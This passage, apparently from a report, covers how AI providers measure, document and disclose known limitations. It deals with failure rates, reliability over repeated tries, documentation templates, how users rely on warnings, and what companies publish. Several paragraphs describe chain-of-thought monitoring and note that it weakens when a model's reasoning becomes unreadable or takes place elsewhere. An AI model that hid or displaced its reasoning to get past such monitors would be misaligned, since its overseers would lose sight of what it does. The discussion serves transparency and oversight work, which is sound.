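Nobody can calculate such weights for what users will ask. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise rate for one wording is a poor predictor of the rate for another. Weights for X-rays can also be wrong, because the hospital may not record drains, its patients may change, or the rare cases may come from a teaching collection where they are unusually easy to see. Weights are least reliable when the users are attackers, because they will repeat whatever input works.

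If the provider is unsure of the weights, it can calculate the rate for several plausible mixes. In the original example, the expected rate falls from 79.5% to 76% as the share of a hospital's patients without a drain rises from 80% to 95%. No mix can bring it below 75%, the rate for the worst subgroup, provided that the subgroup rates hold at that hospital.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

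A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from how close each test came to one. For every question, they estimated the probability that the model would give an undesired answer, even if it usually refused.

They took the ten questions with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the expected highest value among n questions rises roughly linearly with ln n, so they could extend the line to far more questions than they had tested.

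When 900 sampled questions were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which is precise enough to decide whether a problem needs attention but not to promise a customer a rate. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

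### Succeeding every time

Suppose the city's aid agent gets 97% of its tries right. If the tries are independent, the chance that it gets eight in a row right is 0.97⁸, or about 78%.

Repeated tries at the same task are often not independent. If the agent always succeeds on 97% of applications and always fails on the other 3%, there is a 97% chance that all eight tries at a randomly chosen application will succeed. A real agent is usually somewhere between this case and full independence. Rerunning a failed application helps the clerk if failures are random, but not if the agent always fails on that application.

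Assuming that failures are independent understates the chance of a long run of successes and overstates the safety of backups. Suppose one AI system checks another's work and each misses 3% of errors. Multiplying the two rates implies that 0.09% of errors get past both, but if both miss the same errors, the figure is 3%. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

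Testers can avoid the assumption by running each task several times. If c of n tries are correct, the estimated chance that k tries all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%, but its score for four correct answers in a row is 5/15, or 33%. The more common "at least one of four" score would be 100%.

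Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied this in *Humanity's First Exam* to 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong, and a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original. They then tested 18 models without tools, asking each question six times.

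The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in total, the average fell to 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule.

If all 16 answers had been independent, the top five models would have averaged about 60%. They did better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. A provider looking for failures would therefore probably find more by asking a question in four ways than by asking it four times.

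The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the 86% doesn't represent everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individuals working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested them repeatedly.

Scoring rules can also change the result. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted those refusals as failures. Counting both refusals and answers cut off by a length limit as correct would have raised the model's strict score from 63% to 67%.

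### Consistency and harm in agents

Agents have more ways to be inconsistent, since they can take different steps or incur different costs on each run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each task five times. One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

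(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. A useless agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, so this measure means little without the success rate next to it.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose considerably. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The study used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, so it is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere.

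Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score. Their safety measure is 1 minus the product of the probability of a rule violation and its average severity. An agent that did the worst possible damage in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, and averaging this with other good scores would hide the problem.

### The minimum figures

Pan and colleagues recommend defining the failure, the amount of use and the sampling process before analysing any results. A reader needs at least six items from a disclosure to recalculate the rate and adapt it to another setting. The table gives these items for the invented X-ray tool.

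| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | 1,000 images of collapsed lungs, one per patient |
| Failures | 70 missed, of which 20 had a drain and 50 did not |
| Interval | 93% found (95% interval: 91% to 94%) |
| Sampling rule | Every confirmed case at three hospitals in 2025 |
| Weights | 20% without a drain in the test; at 90%, the expected rate is 77% (72% to 83%) |
| Worst subgroup | No drain: 75% of 200 cases found (69% to 80%) |

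These figures cover only missed cases. To measure false alarms, the provider needs a second set of figures from patients without a collapsed lung. If a system can give different answers to the same input, the provider should also report the number of tries per task and the share of tasks on which every try succeeded.

The worst subgroup needs a second test on new cases, like any other suspected weakness, because its low score may be due to chance. If a provider splits its data into 20 subgroups of 50 cases, and the true success rate is 93% in all of them, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 86%.

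## Writing a limitation so that others can use it

Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool knows that the tool misses a quarter of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, but warns hospitals only that "the system may be less accurate in some cases". The warning is true, but a hospital can't act on it. It would fit almost any AI system, and no test result could contradict it.

### The parts of an entry

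A usable entry names the condition in terms the reader can recognise. A doctor can see whether a patient has a chest drain, but cannot tell whether an image is "unlike the training data", because only the provider knows what that data looked like. The entry also has to describe the kind of error, because "less accurate" could mean missed cases or false alarms, which call for opposite precautions.

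Readers also need the failure rate, its uncertainty interval, and the number of cases it is based on. Severity belongs in a separate field.

The evidence and its date show whether the provider tested the limitation or only inferred it. The system version should include settings such as the alert threshold, because a hospital that changes the threshold also changes the miss rate. An update can make a correct entry wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) suggests giving users new descriptions of the model's behavior with each update, since they will otherwise keep relying on what they learned about the old model.

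A deployer mainly wants to know what to do. Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that help people decide whether and how to override the system. They also recommend keeping the descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore constant alerts. A provider with forty known limitations would therefore tell the clinician about a few and record all forty in the technical file.

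The provider should state the risk that remains if the deployer follows the advice. The provider should also record in the entry how it tried to fix the limitation, since a reader may reasonably ask why the limitation is still there. The AI Act requires the provider to try, but Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing one failure can cause others, and that the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find.

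The last part is what the provider did not test.

### One limitation for two readers

Using the invented figures from the previous section, an entry for clinicians could read:

> The absence of an alert does not rule out a collapsed lung. This tool misses about one collapsed lung in four in patients without a chest drain, and about one in forty in patients who already have one. Missed images stay in the normal reading queue, so treatment may come late, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. If you suspect a collapsed lung, the image should be read at once, with or without an alert. This will not help patients in whom nobody suspects one. The manufacturer has not tested the tool on children or on images of patients lying down. Version 2.3 was tested in March 2026 on 1,000 patients from three hospitals.

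The instruction comes first because a busy clinician may read only one line. The entry also gives the miss rate for patients with drains, so readers don't conclude the tool is poor everywhere.

An auditor needs to be able to check and dispute the same claim:

| Part | Auditor's version |
|---|---|
| Condition | Confirmed collapsed lung, no chest drain visible. One radiologist labelled the drains; a second checked 100 images |
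| What goes wrong | The tool raises no alert |
| How often | 50 of 200 missed (25%; 95% interval 20% to 31%), compared with 20 of 800 with a drain (2.5%; 2% to 4%) |
| Severity | Usually delayed treatment; death in the worst case |
| Evidence and date | Every confirmed case at three hospitals in 2025, one image per patient, none used in development. Test report 14, signed 12 March 2026. The team first noticed the problem in older data, and this test confirmed it |
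| System version | 2.3, alert threshold 0.60 |
| What the deployer should do | Have urgent images read without waiting for an alert (instructions for use, section 4) |
| Residual risk | Delay for patients in whom nobody suspects the condition. Where 90% of cases have no drain, the tool will miss about 23% of all cases (17% to 28%). Retraining on more untreated patients did not lower the rate. The provider accepts the risk because the tool never removes an image from the queue |
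| Not tested | Children; patients lying down; whether clinicians follow the advice |

An auditor can use the table to confirm that "one in four" is 50 of 200 and to see weak points that a clinician has no use for, such as the fact that a single radiologist labelled most of the drains.

### What the templates ask for

Several organisations have published templates for this kind of documentation, but most of the templates describe tests or products in general, not individual limitations.

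The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a FactSheet with 23 open questions for companies that sell them AI. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed vendors and officials about the FactSheet and read 39 completed copies. The questions cover performance figures, independent evaluations and the conditions in which the system does poorly, and vendors answer in free text. On the question about conditions, one vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Separate boxes for the condition, the rate and the date would have made it obvious that this answer was incomplete.

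*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions about how a test works. The form's "known limitations" field covers the limitations of the test, not those of the AI system being tested. For HumanEval, a test of programming ability, the limitations listed are that the test has only 164 problems, all in Python, and that models may have trained on the published answers. The X-ray provider would use this field to report that one radiologist labelled most of the drains, but it could fill in the whole form without revealing that its tool misses untreated patients.

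*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and stricter. It applies to benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it sets out 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or nothing. The developer has to name the exact model version and the safeguards that were active during the test. It must also state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether it chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The drafters removed vague prompts because developers can satisfy them without giving readers useful information.

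STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer can get full marks for a badly flawed test if it describes the test well enough for readers to find the flaws. Leaving readers to judge the test itself is sensible, but a buyer could easily mistake a high STREAM score for evidence that the model is safe.

Forms take time to fill in, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software to assemble the record from published sources. The software traces each score to the part of the test and the scoring rule that produced it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from the advanced-maths part of a version called MATH-500. The software also flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. It can't recover a limitation that the provider never published.

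The German electrical engineering association VDE instead grades products from A to G. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) describes the method, VDE SPEC 90012.

| Template | Subject | Questions about limits | Questions about tests | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | A product offered to a government | Intended use, poor operating conditions | Performance figures, independent evaluations | Free text |
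| Eval Factsheets | A test | Limits of the test itself | Data, scoring, checks on robustness | 27 questions, some of them optional |
| STREAM | Results of chemical and biological benchmarks | How much the test can show; what would overturn the conclusions | Version, safeguards, uncertainty, comparison with people | 28 criteria, scored 0, ½ or 1 |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results for many models | Missing information; risks linked to the test | Exact source of each score, settings, who ran the test | Mostly automatic |
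| VDE SPEC 90012 | A product and the procedures behind it | Operating conditions, documented risks | Whether testing took place and what it covered | Grades from A to G |

Another template, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is a July draft from NIST. It covers datasets and models but not whole systems, because NIST considers system-level documentation less mature. For the drain problem, this omits much of what a hospital needs, because how severe a miss is depends on the reading queue, which is part of the system, not the model.

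### How an average grade hides a failure

VDE SPEC 90012 grades a product on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Reliability has ten indicators, eight on design and two on operation. Each gets a grade from A, worth 0 points, to G, worth 6. The assessor averages each group of indicators, rounds to the nearest whole number and converts the result back to a grade:

group score = round((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n).

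The assessor then averages the two group scores and rounds again to get the grade for reliability. Halves round up, towards the worse grade.

Suppose the X-ray tool gets an A on seven design indicators and a G on the eighth, robustness to changed surroundings. Counting A as 0 and G as 6, the average is 6 / 8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, or B. If the tool also gets an A for operation, the design and operation grades average 0.5, which also rounds to 1. A hospital would see a B for reliability even though the tool got the worst possible grade for robustness to changed surroundings.

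Rounding twice can hide even more poor grades. A tool could get three Gs for design, for example in development and testing, robustness, and risk assessment, along with five As. Its design average would be 18 / 8 = 2.25, which rounds to 2, or C. Combined with an A for operation, this gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, so the tool still gets a B. A single average over all ten indicators would be 1.8, which rounds to 2, or C. The official method gives a better grade because the two operation indicators count as much as the eight design indicators.

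Hauschke and Hildebrandt offer a remedy, the *negative anchor*, which is an indicator on which a G makes the whole group a G. But the reliability tables don't mark any indicator as one. The method also takes the lowest grade when a product contains several models or datasets, so it already applies the principle that strength in one place may not make up for weakness in another.

The grades mostly measure procedures. An A for development and testing requires live tests across the operating conditions and a justification of the chosen metrics, but it doesn't depend on the results, so a tool that misses one untreated patient in four could earn it. The specification leaves buyers to choose their own minimum grades, so a hospital should ask for all ten and set a minimum for each one that matters to it.

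### Do readers act on specific warnings?

An entry is useful only if people accept the system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. Cabrera and colleagues tested whether describing specific failures helps people do this. They recruited 225 people online and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds.

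For each task, one group worked without AI. A second saw an AI's answers and was told the AI was 90% accurate. A third got the same information plus a warning on each type of case where the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers chose the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 cases that carried warnings in the third group.

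The warnings worked best on two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, while those who also saw the warnings did not. Over all 30 cases, people who saw the warnings did better on birds and reviews than people working alone, but they weren't significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

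The warnings made no significant difference on the fake reviews they covered, although people could have used them easily. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on flagged reviews and accepted it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The participants averaged less than the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. This is a good reason to put an instruction in the entry as well as a rate.

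These participants were not clinicians, and they saw each warning next to the case it concerned. A doctor who read the instructions for use six months ago would find it much harder to use a warning. To copy the experiment's design, the X-ray tool would have to detect that an image shows no drain and display the warning beside it.

Warnings can also discourage people from relying on a system when it is right. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which users examined an AI system's advice for errors. Users who saw the system's weaknesses early in the exercise underestimated its performance and relied on it less.

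Experience with a system can't replace a written entry. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. People who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If doctors also react mainly to the number of errors they see, a radiologist on a ward full of treated patients would come to trust the X-ray tool, and might then trust it in the emergency department too.

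A provider could instead have the system give no answer where it is known to be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who made treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions worse. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. This increase occurred only among clinicians new to AI. The X-ray tool carries a similar risk whenever it raises no alert.

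### What general disclaimers do

Evidence on general disclaimers, such as "AI can make mistakes", is mostly indirect. The closest comparison in the study by Cabrera and colleagues is the group that knew only that the AI was 90% accurate. Although this figure implies that the AI is sometimes wrong, people in this group still followed it and made mistakes about woodpeckers that people working alone avoided.

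*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of people making diagnoses with a language model. Training in AI literacy did not eliminate their automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. A one-line disclaimer would probably do less than that training. The same paper cites research on second-opinion systems in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. A general disclaimer could make that problem worse, because it doesn't tell people which advice to doubt.

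The evidence favours specific warnings only modestly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed findings on ways to improve reliance, including accuracy figures, explanations and introductory material. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a result that explanations reduce excessive reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. If the same is true of warnings, an entry should include a quick check, such as looking for a chest drain before trusting the absence of an alert.

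### How much to publish

Some of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had commercial reasons to disclose little. One feared that anything it wrote to a US government agency could reach competitors through public-records requests. Another refused to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors also worried about legal risk, and many couldn't answer questions about training data because they had built their products on another company's model.

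These concerns apply much more to some parts of an entry than to others. The drain entry reveals nothing about how the model works, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. It is a better reason to withhold prompts and training methods, which a clinician doesn't need. A written entry shows that the provider knew about the problem, which could hurt the provider in court. But the signed test report shows this too, and a provider that knew and gave no warning would probably be in a worse position.

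The danger that a published limitation will help attackers depends on whether anyone would gain from causing the failure. Hardly anyone would gain from making an X-ray tool miss a collapsed lung, but a published entry explaining which forged payslips a city's aid system accepts would help fraudsters. More generally, Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results that help a buyer decide whether a model is suitable can also help malicious actors. For chatbots, the most sensitive details are working *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

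Developers may also train later models on published test questions, which is a reason to withhold the questions but not the results.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that outside researchers can find mistakes that a company's own staff miss, particularly when the staff work to a tight release schedule. They also point to companies that misled the public about safety. Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Readers who see only a company's conclusions can't tell whether it is being honest.

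### Disclosure in tiers

Providers can avoid part of this conflict by showing the sensitive details only to some readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests three levels of access. The public would get enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, would get more sensitive material under controls. Developers would get the full findings so that they can fix any vulnerabilities. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several AI developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

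Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive information out of its public report without losing points if it confirms in the report that it gave the information to an independent party, and that party adds a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a test question. Their sample removes the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but keeps the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test, so a reader can still judge what kind of question it was.

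A city's aid system could use the same approach. Suppose it accepts 8% of forged payslips that copy the layout of one payroll company, and 1% of other forgeries. The full entry, for the auditor and the developers, would name the company and include the test files. The public entry could read:

> The system can miss forged income documents. In a test in May 2026, it accepted 8% of forgeries of one type and 1% of the rest. The provider has withheld the type and the test files to avoid helping fraudsters. An independent auditor has examined both and confirmed the figures. Until the provider corrects the problem, city staff contact the employers of a random sample of applicants to check their income.

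Only the condition is missing. Residents and researchers still learn how often the system fails, what the city is doing about it, and why the provider has left something out.

But the city needs to know the condition, because its staff could then check every payslip with that layout instead of a random sample. ISED's three proposed levels have no obvious place for a deployer, which needs to know more than the public does but may not count as a trusted overseer. The provider could share the full entry under a confidentiality clause, but public-records law may limit what a city can promise to keep secret. The provider could also show staff the entry on screen without handing over a copy, or build the check into the software so that it sends suspicious payslips to a clerk.

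Tiered disclosure also depends on the independent party. A statement that an auditor "reviewed" withheld results gives readers little assurance if the auditor only read a summary, so the statement should specify what the auditor saw, whether the auditor reran any tests, and who paid for the work.

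## What providers disclose in practice

The limitations section is often the emptiest part of an AI system's documentation. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most often and seldom completed those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Many people who post models there aren't selling anything and don't need anyone's approval, so the study is weak evidence about companies that supply cities and hospitals. Later studies have examined such companies and the leading AI developers.

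### Clear uses, missing results

Kuehnert and colleagues used a rubric to score 39 completed GovAI FactSheets, and interviewed nine vendors and ten officials. The rubric, from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, gives one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for substantive information.

Vendors did best on use and context, where 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score. No sheet got full marks on performance, and 21 reported no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it. Many vendors also left the question about responsible AI blank, answered it with broken links or wrote that the work was in progress.

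The numbers that vendors did give were hard to interpret. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. No vendor reported results on public test data, which a city could have used to compare products. The maker of an office chatbot was unusually candid, reporting 79.5% precision against a target of 90%. But it didn't explain how it measured precision, and a city couldn't tell which questions the chatbot got wrong. Other vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports. Time savings matter to a buyer, but they don't show whether the reports are accurate.

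Vendors scored well on use and context because they explained clearly what their tools were for, such as processing permits or spotting run-down buildings. These scores don't measure whether vendors explained where the tools fail. For example, "Detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults" is a clear statement of intended use. It defines the tool's operating conditions but doesn't disclose the drain problem, which arises within those conditions, in adults without a chest drain.

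Describing a product's use clearly also helps vendors, because customers can find them more easily. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials wanted to know little beyond the product's use. A city finance specialist reported caring only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

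Small vendors without legal staff were the most worried about public-records requests and competitors. Some worried that a rival could work out a product's design from its documentation.

Fear of revealing trade secrets hardly explains the missing results, because an error rate reveals none. Providers more likely omit them because a mediocre figure would look bad next to a rival's blank field. Leaving the field blank also carries no penalty, because the coalition's reviewers mainly check sheets for completeness rather than accuracy.

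Some vendors had found that openness helped their business. One said sharing more had brought better opportunities with state and local governments. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't expect the city to use the answer against it. Everyone interviewed had some connection to the coalition, so vendors that avoid such initiatives may well disclose less.

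### Scores without the settings

The problem is the opposite for general-purpose models, whose developers and testers publish huge numbers of results. Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards software to about 100,000 of these results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 records, each for one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring it. Of these records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test.

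The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% of records, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Either setting can change a score. For example, a model may hit the length limit before it reaches an answer, and the tester will count that as a mistake. No record of an agent test included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's run.

For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had published results. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

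Reuel and colleagues also checked how much documentation existed for each benchmark, using 28 fields on matters such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this information, or about three fields. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the software takes much of its information from a collection of automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A field the researchers added, on whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, was empty for every benchmark. It relies on developers volunteering the answer.

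Completeness is also a poor guide to quality. The software checks only whether a field has content, so a benchmark full of wrong answer keys could score 100%. The figure describes benchmarks, not models, so a buyer can't use it to grade a developer.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, and it was usually not the developer. The share reported only by the developer was highest for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and was only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. When only one party reports a result, readers have no second score to compare it with. Several organisations had published the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of them. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers cannot check because the settings are missing.

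### What the leading developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to usage policies. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

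The fall in the average is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers made several of the others stricter, and 55 were new. Fewer companies also cooperated, with seven writing their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

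The results on testing are more useful for judging disclosure of limitations:

| What the company published about its main model | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Results showing how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
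| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

Nine companies named risks, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results for them at release. Similarly, vendors named a measure on some FactSheets but gave no figure. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

The index can't show how many companies disclose ordinary limitations, because the 2025 edition merged limitations, trustworthiness and risks into a single category. A company could presumably earn the point for risk tests by reporting on biological weapons, without disclosing which languages its model gives worse answers in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that no standardised data exists for tracking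 fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

Developers have disclosed more about how they monitor their models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*, and developers use software to search this text for signs of harmful behaviour. This safeguard gets weaker if the text becomes unreadable or if the model does its real reasoning elsewhere. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about this safeguard by mid-October 2026. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for usefulness and practicality.

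| Indicator | What a reader could learn from it | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check that the model depends on it | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the reasoning the model actually used | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
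| Uplift | How much better the monitor works with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full |

"Partial" usually meant that the company had reported on only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or provided summaries rather than raw data. Companies with the same grade differ in some ways. Google DeepMind reports readability in the form that Davies and Bearman recommend, but doesn't systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI report on faithfulness, but use different methods. Even the uplift results, which earned full marks, come from different tasks and measures, so a reader can't rank the three companies.

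Davies and Bearman argue that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has already reported each. That is a little generous, since no company fully disclosed four of the five. Nearly all the results also come from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders would struggle to repeat.

Some of what the companies published was plainly unfavourable to them. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind made a milder admission about Gemini 4 Argon. These are known limitations in the strict sense, because each company described a specific way in which a safeguard had become weaker. No rule required that level of detail. OpenAI's statement drew critical press coverage and questions from a US senator, but the company released the model anyway. Other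 developers could conclude either that candour is damaging or that a company can withstand the consequences.

### Approved medical devices

Medical AI devices usually have to satisfy the FDA before they can be sold in the United States, but public information about them is still often incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 cleared devices. The study design was unreported for 46.7% of them, the size of the training sample for more than half, and the demographic make-up of the patients for 95.5%. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had reported outcomes for patients.

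Disclosure is only somewhat better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the device finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the public summaries, more than in earlier years. A hospital choosing an X-ray tool from this group would often not learn how many cases the tool misses overall, let alone how many in patients without a drain.

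Documents written for hospitals have the same problem. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of radiology products approved in Japan, which serve much the same purpose as instructions for use. The inserts did not give results for demographic groups or describe the conditions under which the manufacturers had validated the software. Some of this information may be available in white papers, journal articles or the regulator's reports, but a radiologist would have to search for it.

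Manufacturers may have run tests that don't appear in the public record. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of devices for children, acknowledges that public documents don't include all the evidence that FDA reviewers saw. For example, a manufacturer may have given the agency separate results for men and women but left them out of the public summary.

This is a weaker excuse for missing evidence on patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025, and draws on published studies and trial registrations as well as the agency's documents. A trial large enough to measure whether patients recover better would usually appear in at least one of these sources. For nearly all the devices, the most likely explanation is that nobody has run one. This matters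 particularly for triage software, because finding more collapsed lungs helps patients only if they then receive treatment sooner.

### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

The medical evidence suggests that a duty to convince a regulator adds fairly little to the public record unless the law also specifies what to publish. GovAI's experience suggests the same. Vendors have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but they can write whatever they like in each box, and many met the requirement with a few general sentences.

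Companies comply more consistently when the expected document is specific and familiar. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish their terms of use, a log of changes and a list of prohibited uses. Wan and colleagues attribute these high scores to legal obligations and normal practice when launching a product. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly on information such as usage policies rather than test results. The index can't show what the newer laws have achieved because it covers models that the companies and researchers selected in May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and before California's law took effect.

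Kuehnert and colleagues do not settle whether the AI Act's compulsory documentation will make companies more open or more guarded. They contrast the Act with New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits to calculate an *impact ratio* comparing how often a tool selects people from different groups. A company can't satisfy such a rule by writing that it takes fairness seriously, but it can still choose a dataset that makes its tool look fairer if the rule allows it.

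Article 13 of the AI Act falls between the FactSheet and the New York law, because it requires accuracy figures but lets the provider choose the tests. Judging by the FactSheets, many providers will probably describe the intended use well and the failures badly, at least until technical standards or the authorities become more specific. The Act could still produce better results than GovAI has, because authorities will be able to penalise a provider that leaves out a known limitation, and the detailed test reports will go into a confidential file, giving providers much less reason to worry about competitors.

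IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than the law demands and stay in business. Voluntary disclosure works well for a company whose customers value it, and the three highest scorers in the index all sell mainly to other businesses. It works much less well for the people a system affects, such as patients or applicants for financial aid, because they don't choose the supplier and can't refuse to buy from it.

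### Why the information is missing

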